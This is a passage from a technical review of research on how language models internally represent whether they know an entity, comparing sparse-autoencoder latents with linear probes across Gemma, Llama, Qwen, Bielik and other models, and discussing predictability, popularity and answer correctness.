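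In the opposite direction, part of the problem remains even with the shared wording. Probes trained on cities and tested on writers score 0.978, 0.918, 0.825 and 0.816, from the smallest model to the largest. The two lowest scores in the original experiment also came from probes trained on cities, so the wording may account for only some of their drop. Brzezinka did not repeat those two pairs with the shared wording.

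He suggests that a probe fitted to places generalises less well to other domains because the vectors for places are more tightly clustered, but he did not test this. The small training sets probably contribute. Each probe learns from 84 names, each represented by a vector of 1,536 to 4,096 entries, so many directions can separate the training names perfectly. Some of these directions may reflect something that only famous cities have in common rather than familiarity in general, and training on cities alone does little to favour the general direction.

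The probe trained on writers works for both writers and cities, so such a direction does exist in these models. The weak results from cities to writers therefore show that a detector trained on one type can miss a shared signal, not that the model lacks one.

The shared signal does not seem to depend on the same few attention heads in every domain. Brzezinka also ranked the heads by how well the spread of their attention separates famous from fabricated names, and at every model size only one or two heads were in the top twenty for all four domains. This result is correlational, so a smaller set of heads could still produce the signal earlier in the network.

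Transfer is weaker outside the Bielik family. Brzezinka ran the same Polish dataset on two chat models from Google's Gemma-4 family, E4B and 12B, and found mean transfer AUROCs of only 0.74 and 0.77. A likely reason is that many of the "famous" entities are famous mainly in Poland, and a probe trained on names that Gemma-4 barely recognises learns little that applies to other domains. Even within a single domain, the probes average only 0.85 and 0.91 in these models, and the signal is weakest for athletes and musicians, the domains with the most local celebrities.

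### Changing the question from Polish to English

The cities experiment shows that wording can affect a probe, and a change of language might affect it more. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on the same dataset with the four Bielik models and the two Gemma-4 models. He replaced the Polish question with an English one, such as "Who is …?", and left the entity's name unchanged. He then trained a probe on prompts in one language and applied it at the same layer to prompts in the other.

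When the training and test entities are the same, probes tested in a new language keep 96 to 101% of their within-language AUROC for distinguishing famous from fabricated names, and 92 to 100% for distinguishing famous from obscure names. A result above 100% means the probe did slightly better in the new language.

This test is rather easy, because the probe has already learned from each name in the other language. Brzezinka therefore ran a second version in which the names used for testing did not appear in the training set. The Bielik probes still kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%. (The paper's discussion section still describes this experiment as one that remains to be done, although its results and limitations sections both report it.)

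The Gemma-4 figures are worse than the percentages suggest, because random guessing already has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a probe that scored 0.90 in its original language would retain 56% of that score even if it did no better than guessing in another language. If it retained 74%, it would score about 0.67, and its advantage over guessing would fall by more than half, from 0.40 to 0.17. If it retained 93%, it would score 0.84 and keep most of its advantage.

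In the easier version, the same Gemma-4 models still scored about 98% at telling famous names from fabricated ones. The difference suggests that their probes relied partly on features of the particular training names, which stayed the same when the question changed. Testing on held-out entities can reveal this kind of error, which a high score on the original names would have hidden.

Brzezinka concludes that Gemma-4's signal is weaker because of how familiar the model is with the entities, which fits its weak results on Polish athletes and musicians. Difficulty with Polish questions does not seem to explain the weaker signal, because probes trained and tested on English questions have an average AUROC between 0.001 and 0.034 lower than those trained and tested on Polish ones.

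Bielik's probes work when the question changes but the type of entity stays the same, and a probe trained on writers works on cities when the question stays the same. Performance dropped from writers to cities when both the question and the type of entity changed. Together, the two experiments suggest a narrower problem than sensitivity to wording in general.

The English prompts kept the names in Polish. A probe trained on questions about "Warszawa" was tested on "What is Warszawa?", not on "What is Warsaw?". The experiment shows that Bielik's signal persists when the question changes but the name stays the same. This is an easier test than whether the model recognises the same city by its English name.

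## Which other models show the signal, and does a linear probe read it as well?

Ferrando and colleagues detected the signal in Gemma 2 with SAE latents, and Brzezinka detected it in Bielik and Gemma-4 with linear probes. The studies used different models and methods, so they can't show which method works better. Determining that requires running the same search on a new model and running both methods on one model.

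### The same search in Llama 3.1 8B

Ferrando and colleagues repeated their search on Llama 3.1 8B with the SAEs from Llama Scope. The middle layers again had the best latents, both for single types of entity and for all four types together. They consider this noteworthy because Google and Meta trained the two models separately, and the SAEs also differed, with Llama Scope using Top-K training and Gemma Scope using JumpReLU. If the result came from one company's data or one SAE training method, it would probably not have appeared in both models. However, the types of entity, the attributes and the scoring rule stayed the same, so a bias in the labels, such as the one from cities with revealing names, could also have affected the Llama results.

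The two Llama latents also fire at very different rates on ordinary web text, 2.6% of tokens for the unknown-entity latent and 0.2% for the known-entity latent, whereas the two rates are almost equal in each Gemma model. The 2.6% rate is above the 2% limit that Ferrando and colleagues set in their search, though they applied the limit to a different collection of text. A latent that fires this often may well respond to other things besides unfamiliar names.

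### A latent and two probes in Qwen3.6-27B

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried both methods on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. He used a Top-K SAE to look for the same pattern. He mainly tested whether intervening on such latents makes refusals better calibrated (it did not), but he also measured how well three detectors separate known from unknown entities across types.

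| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE latent (layer 31) | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Logistic regression probe (layer 32) | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |
| Difference of means | 0.859 | |

Logistic regression is a standard way to fit a linear probe. Vicentino's version includes a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting.

The signal is strongest in the middle of the network, as in Gemma and Llama. Vicentino compares this with a peak around layer 9 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but Ferrando and colleagues found that peak in the base version, so the comparison is between a base model and one with further training. His result also extends the pattern to a larger and much newer model.

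Vicentino calls the latent and the probes "statistically indistinguishable" and concludes that the SAE contributes interpretability, not better classification. The conclusion is well supported, since the latent has the lowest AUROC of the three. The claim that they are indistinguishable is weaker, because the test appears to have been small. By a standard approximation, intervals this wide correspond to roughly 50 to 65 known entities and as many unknown ones, if the groups are equal in size. A test that small could easily miss a real difference.

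Checking whether intervals overlap is also a poor way to compare two detectors on the same names. A name that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other, so part of the uncertainty cancels in the difference between their AUROCs. If the two estimates were uncorrelated, the gap of 0.073 would be about 1.4 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 2.1, which most researchers would count as significant. The data are compatible with no difference, but they suggest the probe may be better.

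If the same names were used both to choose the latent and to score it, its AUROC of 0.814 is too high and could hide some of the probe's advantage. Vicentino gives 200 latents as 0.3% of the dictionary, so the dictionary has roughly 65,000. With 50 entities per group, the best of 65,000 uninformative latents could reach a separation score of about 0.4 by chance, or an AUROC of about 0.7. The same rough calculation gave a separation score of 0.1 for groups of 1,000. An AUROC of 0.814 would still be hard to explain by chance alone.

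### "Known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes "known entity" features in the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like latents, these features are entries in a learned dictionary, but the dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. An SAE reconstructs the vector it reads at one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder predicts what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add to the residual stream, so its features describe steps in the computation and not just the state between steps. Features for known entities or known answers become active when a question names Michael Jordan but not when it names the invented Michael Batkin, in which case Claude declines to answer. According to Anthropic, features that favour declining are active by default and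 the known-entity features suppress them. Because the model comes from another company and the dictionary has a different training objective, this result makes it less likely that the signal is an accident of SAE training. But the evidence comes from tracing individual prompts and includes no detection rate to compare with the figures for Qwen.

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder built a dataset of prompts on which models invent facts about unknown entities, and used sparse projections to extract directions associated with this behavior. Such a direction need not match an unknown-entity latent, because it could reflect whether the model will invent an answer as well as whether the name is unfamiliar.

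### Predicting how much a model knows

All the detectors so far sort entities into two groups. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) instead trained a probe, KEEN ("Knowledge Estimation of ENtities"), to predict what share of questions about an entity a model will answer correctly.

They took 3,472 entities from PopQA, an existing set of factual questions, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each from Wikidata. The probe never sees these questions. Its input comes from the prompt "This document describes", followed by the name. Gottesman and Geva took the residual-stream vector at the entity-final token from three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way up the network, rescaled each entry to lie between 0 and 1, and averaged the three vectors to get z. The prediction is

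predicted accuracy = σ(θ·z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They trained on 65% of the entities, used 15% for development and tested on the remaining 20%, about 700 names that the probe had not seen.

| Model | KEEN probe | Last attention output | Last MLP output | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
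| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The figures are correlations with the model's accuracy on each entity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The attention and MLP columns show results for probes of the same form that read only the output of one sublayer in the top layer. These probes do worse in every model, which suggests that the signal is easier to read from the running sum in upper-middle layers than from the output of any single late sublayer.

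A correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 accounts for only about a third to just under half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Some of the rest is noise that no probe could predict. If a model has an even chance of getting each question right, its measured accuracy on five questions has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Asking more questions about each entity would probably raise the correlations.

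The separation scores can't show whether the signal is gradual, because they leave out entities with exactly one right answer. Gottesman and Geva kept partly known entities in their data, and their probe could predict graded accuracy to a useful degree. Unless that correlation comes entirely from the extremes, it shows that the entity-final vector carries more than whether the entity is known or unknown, though it does not prove that any single latent is graded.

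The probe also predicts accuracy in longer text. Gottesman and Geva compared the predictions of a probe trained on question-answering accuracy with FActScore, a measure of how many claims in a generated text have support. For biographies by Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.62. The question-answering and biography datasets shared only one entity, so the probe could not have achieved this by memorising names. Probes trained on the biographies themselves reached 0.66 to 0.77.

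A model can recognize the name in a question and still answer with the wrong entity, even a familiar one, such as Paris for the birthplace of someone born in Lyon. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains detectors for such errors on a mixture of long answers and short trivia answers, and tests whether they classify each entity in a model's own text as supported or hallucinated. The shared test set has 2,000 prompts for long answers. The paper also tests the detectors on medical questions and on mathematics problems without entities, both absent from training. For mathematics, an answer's score is the detector's highest score on any of its tokens. A detector for this task has to assess whether an entity fits the claim around it, which a latent at the end of the name in the question cannot do. The separation score and the hallucination score therefore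 measure different abilities, and a detector that does well on one may do poorly on the other.

### Which detector works on new data?

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can do well on data like its training set and then fail when the data change. A latent chosen from a fixed dictionary has less room to fit accidents of the training set, so it might generalise better. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this for *answerability*, whether a model can answer a question. Answerability is related to familiarity but broader. A question can be unanswerable because the accompanying passage leaves out the answer, even if every name in the passage is famous.

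They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents, at layers 20 and 31. Their main training data were 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, some of which cannot be answered from the passage. They read the vector at the prompt's last token, selected the latents that best predicted answerability, and fitted only a scale and an offset for each. They then applied these latents, and linear probes trained on the same examples, to four other datasets.

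On new SQuAD questions, at layer 31, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9. The results on the other datasets varied widely:

- **Equations with or without undefined variables:** several latents and the probe did well at layer 31, though both did considerably worse at layer 20.
- **IDK, a set of short reading questions similar to SQuAD:** a few of the top latents matched the probe.
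- **BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:** the latents did badly.
- **Celebrity names:** the probe did badly at layer 31, while a few of the top latents did considerably better.

The celebrity test comes closest to measuring what the known-entity latents detect. One prompt mentions an article about the actor Gerard Butler and asks whether the model knows his age, and another uses the same wording but names Tania Scott. At layer 20, both the probe and almost all the latents selected on SQuAD did very badly on this test. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched the same layer using the celebrity examples, they found latents in the dictionary that worked well and that the search on SQuAD had not selected.

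This supports Ferrando and colleagues' decision to rank latents by their worst score across four entity types, because a search on a single dataset can miss a latent that works well elsewhere.

Heindrich and colleagues found that adding latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but accuracy on the other datasets did not rise above that of the best single latent and sometimes fell. A combination has more weights to fit, so it gains some of a probe's flexibility and some of its weaknesses. The best single latent is also hard to beat because it can only be identified by testing on those datasets, so someone with only SQuAD labels would not know which latent to pick.

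Neither method is better overall. The probe is the safer choice when the labeled examples resemble the cases it will be used on. Otherwise, both methods can fail, and on celebrity names the probe failed more often at layer 31. Heindrich and colleagues studied one model and one broad property, so their results don't show how the known-entity latent would compare with a probe on companies, for example. The original experiments don't show this either, because Ferrando and colleagues did not include a linear probe as a baseline.

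### How many labels, and how easy to read?

Training an SAE requires no labels, but choosing the right latent does. Chance has little influence on that choice with thousands of labeled entities per type, as in Gemma, but a lot with about 50 per group, as the intervals for Qwen suggest. A difference-of-means direction requires only two averages and no search, and in Qwen it came within 0.03 of logistic regression. A full probe can also work with few labels if the task is easy enough, as Brzezinka's did with 84 names each.

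Heindrich and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which SAE latents beat ordinary probes on very small or corrupted datasets. Probes generally do better, however, which is why Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has specified. Ferrando and colleagues were already looking for the distinction between known and unknown entities and used labels to find it, so a probe should have the advantage on this kind of task.

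The advantage of a latent is that researchers can inspect it. They can run it over a large collection of text, see every token on which it fires, and notice if, for example, half of them are misspellings. A probe also scores every token, but its direction may mix several properties that happened to differ between the two groups it was trained on. A latent may also mix properties, as the high firing rate in Llama suggests, but it was not fitted to those two groups, so it is less likely to combine their accidental differences.

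Gottesman and Geva made a probe easier to read in another way. They translated each entity's vector into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary and trained the probe on those scores. The probe was as accurate as before when it used the whole vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, but few people could make sense of that many weights. When it used only the 50 most influential tokens, a person could read the list and look for topics that the model knows well or badly, but the probe's correlation with accuracy fell. The drop ranged from 0.04 in Pythia 6B (0.68 to 0.64) to 0.11 in Llama 2 7B (0.64 to 0.53).

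### Would another dictionary contain the same latent?

A linear probe depends on the model and the labels, but a latent also depends on the SAE, and a different SAE for the same layer can divide the same information differently among its latents.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the vector at an obscure player's name is the sum of one direction for "unknown" and another for "player". A small dictionary with a latent for each has to activate both, which adds 0.6 to the loss if the penalty λ is 0.3 for each active latent. A wider dictionary has room for a single "unknown player" latent whose direction is the sum of the two. It reconstructs the vector equally well and adds only 0.3. Training therefore tends to produce the specialised latent wherever there is room for it, which researchers call *feature splitting*.

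Here is an invented example of what splitting would do to the search. The figures are separation scores for unknown entities.

| Dictionary and latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: unknown name | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.85** |
| Wide: unknown person | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide: unknown title | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Wide: unknown place | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

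The search finds an excellent general latent in the narrow dictionary but none in the wide one, although the model and its vectors are the same. A detector that fires whenever any of the three specialised latents fires would recover most of the signal. The choice of dictionary would not affect a linear probe, because it reads the vector directly.

*Absorption* is a less tidy version of this. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes latents for the first letter of a word that fail to fire on some words with that letter because a latent for the particular word fires instead. An unknown-entity latent could fail in a similar way. If another latent specialised in unfamiliar titles that sound like love songs, the general one might not fire on them. It would then miss more new songs, even though the model still represented them as unknown.

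A dictionary with too few latents may have the opposite problem, merging unfamiliar names and rare technical terms into one latent that fires on more text than its label suggests. A stronger penalty (larger λ) favours higher thresholds, which make latents ignore more borderline names.

The random seed used to train an SAE can change which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents. They report that Top-K SAEs depended more on the seed than an older design, and both the Llama and the Qwen results come from Top-K training. Linear probes look more stable. In Heindrich and colleagues' experiments, probes fitted with different seeds pointed in similar directions, while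 the top SAE latents were only slightly similar to the probes and even less similar to one another. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is one reason the usual search misses latents that generalise. They also found no answerability latent in the Llama 3 SAEs they tried.

No study appears to have tested the known-entity latents in this way. Ferrando and colleagues used one SAE per layer, with the default sparsity, and did not repeat the search with another width or seed. Their results do provide some indirect evidence, because the SAEs for different layers of Gemma 2 2B are separate dictionaries and the separation scores stay high from about layer 9 onwards. A latent of this kind must therefore have emerged in many of them, so it is unlikely to be a one-off accident of training. But all those SAEs follow the same training recipe, and a much wider dictionary might still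 split the latent by entity type. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of up to a million latents, so researchers could check this for some layers without training anything new.

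## Do the latents track knowledge, popularity or the predictability of a name?

A known-entity latent could be responding to something other than knowledge, even if one appeared in every dictionary. The second half of a famous player's name is usually easy to predict from the first half. The name also tends to look more ordinary than an obscure player's and occurs far more often in training text, and the model gets more facts about the famous player right. These differences probably occur together in the entities that Ferrando and colleagues used, so a high separation score could reflect any of them.

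### Predictable tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. "James" is almost certain after "LeBron", while "Brown" is one of many plausible surnames after "Wilson". An unknown-entity latent might therefore indicate only that the last token of a name was surprising, and a known-entity latent only that it was expected. Ferrando and colleagues call this the *token likelihood hypothesis*.

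They tested the hypothesis on FineWeb. For every token, they calculated each latent's activation and the probability the model had given that token based on the preceding text. They argue that the two numbers should correlate strongly if the hypothesis is true. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is a rough calculation from those two.

| Model | Latent | Share of tokens on which it fires | Correlation with token probability | Implied difference in probability, in standard deviations |
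|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Known | 0.6% | 0.067 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown | 0.5% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Known | 0.9% | 0.062 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unknown | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown | 2.6% | 0.047 | 0.30 |

No correlation with predictability exceeds 0.067. Ferrando and colleagues call these correlations negligible and conclude that predictability alone cannot explain the latents. They also found no substantial correlation between the latents and either the predictability of the surrounding tokens or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

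But a latent that is almost always silent can hardly produce a large correlation with anything. If we treat it as simply on or off, its correlation with token probability is

r = (μ_on − μ_off) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of tokens on which it fires, μ_on and μ_off are the average probabilities of the tokens on which it does and does not fire, and σ is the standard deviation of the probabilities. For a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens, the square root is only 0.07. Suppose that tokens have an average probability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and that the latent fires only on tokens with a probability of zero. The dependence could hardly be stricter, yet the correlation would be about −0.07.

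The last column of the table applies the formula in reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent's correlation of 0.067 implies that the tokens that activate it have an average probability 0.87 standard deviations higher than other tokens. This is a large difference in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The conversion is approximate because real activations vary in strength, but it shows that these correlations are too crude to rule the hypothesis out.

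The unknown-entity latents fit the hypothesis less well, because their correlations should be negative but are zero or slightly positive. Ferrando and colleagues still report that the tokens these latents fire on tend to have lower probabilities than the baseline, an effect they call modest. The two results are compatible if, among those tokens, a latent is most active on the more probable ones.

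The low firing rates are better evidence than the correlations. Ordinary text is full of improbable tokens, such as figures, the first words of sentences and changes of subject. A latent that responded to low probability alone would fire on far more than 0.5% of tokens, so the simplest version of the hypothesis is wrong. A narrower version could still be true, in which the latent fires only when a name ends in a surprising token. The test is weak evidence for or against this because most tokens in FineWeb are not the ends of names.

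One of the paper's examples counts against the narrower version. The unknown-entity latent fires after "the movie 20 Angry", even though "Men" is probably still a likely next token because of the real title, "12 Angry Men".

A fairer test would use the entities from the original search. For each one, a researcher would record the probability of the entity-final token and whether the latent fires there, then compare known and unknown entities whose final tokens are equally probable. Here are two invented outcomes for an unknown-entity latent:

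| Probability of the last token | Outcome A: fires on known / unknown | Outcome B: fires on known / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 10% / 80% | 75% / 80% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 5% / 75% | 40% / 45% |
| Above 0.5 | 5% / 70% | 5% / 10% |

Suppose that 80% of unknown names are in the top row, 15% in the middle and 5% at the bottom, and that known names have the opposite distribution. The overall separation score is then 0.74 in outcome A and 0.58 in outcome B, so both latents appear to separate known names from unknown ones. Within each row, however, the score is at least 0.65 in A but only 0.05 in B, which shows that the latent in B responds to predictability and the one in A to something else.

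The probability of the whole name would be a useful second measure, because the surprising part of "20 Angry Men" comes early.

Matching names on predictability can also remove differences in familiarity, because predictability is partly a result of familiarity. A model assigns a high probability to "James" after "LeBron" because LeBron James appeared in its training data. If the separation score stayed high after matching, that would be strong evidence that the latent registers more than predictability, but a score of zero would be harder to interpret. The most informative names would be familiar ones that are hard to predict and unfamiliar ones that are easy to predict. For example, a famous city whose name is a single token is hard to predict after "the city of", while the last token of an obscure surname may be almost certain given the earlier ones.

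### Names that look odd

Ferrando and colleagues searched for latents using only real entities, so the separation scores cannot come from invented names. But a latent might still respond to unusual strings of letters, which obscure real names can also be.

The best evidence on this comes from the Polish models in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, whose dataset includes famous, obscure and fabricated names. Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity in an MLP is at the last token of the question. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then

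pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + …

The concentration is 1 for four neurons at (2, 0, 0, 0) and 0.25 when all four are at 1. One divided by the concentration gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. He also calculated the entropy of the same shares, which rises as activity spreads out. Neither measure has weights to fit. The labels only determine which layer and which of the two measures to report, which leaves much less room than a probe does for fitting incidental spelling patterns.

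The better of the two measures separates famous from obscure real names with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 across the four domains. It separates famous from fabricated names equally well (0.95 to 1.00), so the signal doesn't come mainly from some names being made up. Name length doesn't explain the signal either, since token count alone separates famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of only 0.69 in the two smaller models and 0.52 in the two larger ones.

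Oddness seems to have some effect. Like the probes, these measures separate obscure from fabricated athletes, though less well, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. Part of that separation comes from luck in choosing the best layer. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and fabricated athletes and chose the best layer again, the AUROC reached 0.70 to 0.71 in 5% of the shuffles. The 0.70 for obscure versus fabricated athletes in the 1.5B model could therefore be chance, while the scores of 0.82 and 0.81 in the 7B and 11B models probably reflect a real difference.

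In a later and larger dataset, Brzezinka tested how well spelling alone separates real from fabricated Polish names. A classifier given only the letters of a name, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.786, while probes on the largest model of each of four families scored 0.859 to 0.934. Spelling alone thus gave about two thirds to four fifths of the probes' advantage over guessing. The probes may not use spelling, but a good score on real versus invented names is weak evidence that they detect familiarity.

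Comparing only real names avoids the problem of invented strings but does not remove every effect of spelling. Brzezinka did not match names by how common their parts are, and a name such as "Warszawa" is a common string largely because the city is famous. This makes it almost impossible to separate how ordinary a name looks from how popular the entity is.

### Popularity

If a familiarity signal reflects how often an entity appeared in the model's training data, it should rise gradually from obscure names to famous ones. Comparing only famous, obscure and fabricated groups cannot test this well, so Brzezinka built a dataset that covers the whole range. For each of the same four domains, he ranked Polish entities by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over twelve months, divided the ranking into deciles, and took 30 entities from each. He added 60 fabricated names per domain, for a total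 of 1,200 real entities and 240 fabricated ones. He chose the fabricated names so that their length in tokens barely distinguished them from the real ones.

He then trained a probe in each of twelve instruction-tuned models to separate entities in the three most popular deciles from the fabricated names. The key measure is the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among the real entities. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

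| Family | Main training | Rank correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Polish | 0.35 (1.5B), 0.43 (4.5B), 0.44 (7B), 0.57 (11B) |
| PLLuM | Other models, then further pretraining on Polish | 0.29 (4B), 0.36 (8B), 0.28 (12B) |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 0.09 (E4B), 0.09 (12B) |
| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 0.08 (1.7B), −0.01 (4B), 0.11 (14B) |

Brzezinka acknowledges that training on the most popular entities makes the probe more likely to track popularity. But he trained the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 probes the same way and found almost no correlation with popularity, so the training procedure alone does not produce a correlation.

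Model size is not the main factor either, since Qwen3-14B has a much lower correlation than the smallest Bielik. The Bielik and PLLuM models share extensive training on Polish text. Brzezinka calculates a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between the Polish and other models, but warns that models within each of the four families are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to four than twelve.

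Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B still separate real from fabricated names fairly well (0.871 and 0.859), even though their scores hardly distinguish a celebrity from a village footballer. One likely explanation is that they know little about any of these people, so their probes learned some other difference, such as spelling. The models' answers fit this explanation. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 240 real entities and had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, grade them. Even in the most popular decile, Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time. Bielik-11B rose from 6% in the least popular decile to 68% in the most popular. (A second grader, GPT-5.2, agreed on about 90% of the 960 answers it checked, and Bielik's increase remained.)

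A comparison of two PLLuM models with the models they were built from comes closest to an experiment. The correlation rises from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in PLLuM-8B. The models in each pair have the same architecture and size, and Brzezinka attributes the increase to Polish pretraining alone.

However, both PLLuM models are instruction-tuned, and Brzezinka does not specify whether the earlier checkpoints are. He calls them "base" checkpoints, which could mean that they were only pretrained or simply that they were the starting points for PLLuM. If they were only pretrained, the comparison combines the effects of Polish pretraining and instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is unlikely to teach a model which Polish writers are popular, but it could change what the model represents at the last token of a question, where Brzezinka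 read the activations and where a chat model is about to answer. Running the same probes on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B would separate the two effects.

Even in Bielik-11B, where the rank correlation is 0.57, page views account for only about a third of the variation in the probe's ranking. The score could reflect other things, but page views are also an imperfect measure of exposure. They cover a recent twelve-month period, after the models' training data ended, and depend partly on recent news. Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted a model's accuracy on an entity about twice as well as Wikipedia page views did, which also suggests that page views miss something.

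A more direct measure is the number of times an entity occurs in the training text itself. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted some 10,000 terms in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train OLMo, a model with public training data. They compared the counts with how simply the model represents different relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map

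o ≈ W·s + b

from the subject's vector s in a middle layer to the vector o from which the model produces its answer. They then used the map to edit a subject's vector, so that the model would give another subject's answer, and recorded how often this worked.

Across relations in the OLMo models, the success rate of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and their answers occur together, and at 0.66 with how often the subjects occur. Once subjects and answers occurred together about 1,000 times on average, the edits in OLMo-7B almost always worked. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of these maps to estimate how often a term had occurred in training, and these estimates were much better than those based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy alone.

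Exposure therefore affects a model's internal vectors in ways that don't fully show in its predictions, so the known-entity latents could plausibly track popularity. The result also suggests that exposure to a name alongside facts about it matters more than exposure to the name alone. But Merullo and colleagues studied maps for whole relations, and a latent that recognises entities might behave differently.

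Counting an entity's mentions in training data accurately takes some care. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds up the counts for each entity's different names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". For 40% of moderately common entities, *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing entities through training data, finds at least 20 more correct passages than a search for name strings. The passages that string searches miss would make obscure entities look even rarer than they are.

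None of these studies compares Ferrando and colleagues' latents with the popularity of the entities. A rough comparison would be easy because the entities come from Wikidata, which links each one to its Wikipedia articles in different languages. The number of these links could serve as a measure of popularity, since Brzezinka found that it gave nearly the same results as page views.

### Does a familiar name mean correct answers?

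A model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, each Bielik model answered a question five times about each of 42 famous athletes, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers. Under the strict standard, an athlete counts only if all five answers are entirely correct.

| Model | Probe AUROC, famous versus fabricated athletes | Athletes correct, strict grading | Athletes correct, lenient grading |
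|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smaller models often identify an athlete correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The strict standard exaggerates the problem because it also penalises answers cut off at the 64-token limit and counts any verdict the software could not read as "incorrect". The lenient standard allows omissions and cut-off answers but still counts invented major achievements as errors. Scores under this standard show the same steep increase with model size.

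The 1.5B model's activations distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, although the model cannot reliably answer a one-sentence question about most of the famous ones. This is good evidence that the probe does not measure correctness. It is weaker evidence that familiarity stays the same as models grow, because famous and invented names are easy to tell apart and a score near 1.0 leaves little room for improvement. On the graded dataset, the correlation with page views does increase with model size within the Bielik family.

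Brzezinka also tested whether activations can separate right from wrong answers *within* the famous group. He tried three standards of correctness in each model, and eight of the twelve combinations had at least eight athletes with right answers and eight with wrong ones. In those eight combinations, the probes had AUROCs from 0.584 to 0.929, and three did no better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. The best result, in the 11B model, included only nine athletes with wrong answers. He describes the outcome as mostly negative, which seems right, though tests on groups this small could miss a moderate effect.

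He found that semantic entropy predicted correctness better. This method takes several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how much the groups vary. A model that gives five different birthplaces is probably guessing. Semantic entropy's AUROC for correctness was 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But these figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, about whom almost any answer is wrong. The activation measures were tested on the harder task of separating right from wrong answers among 42 celebrities.

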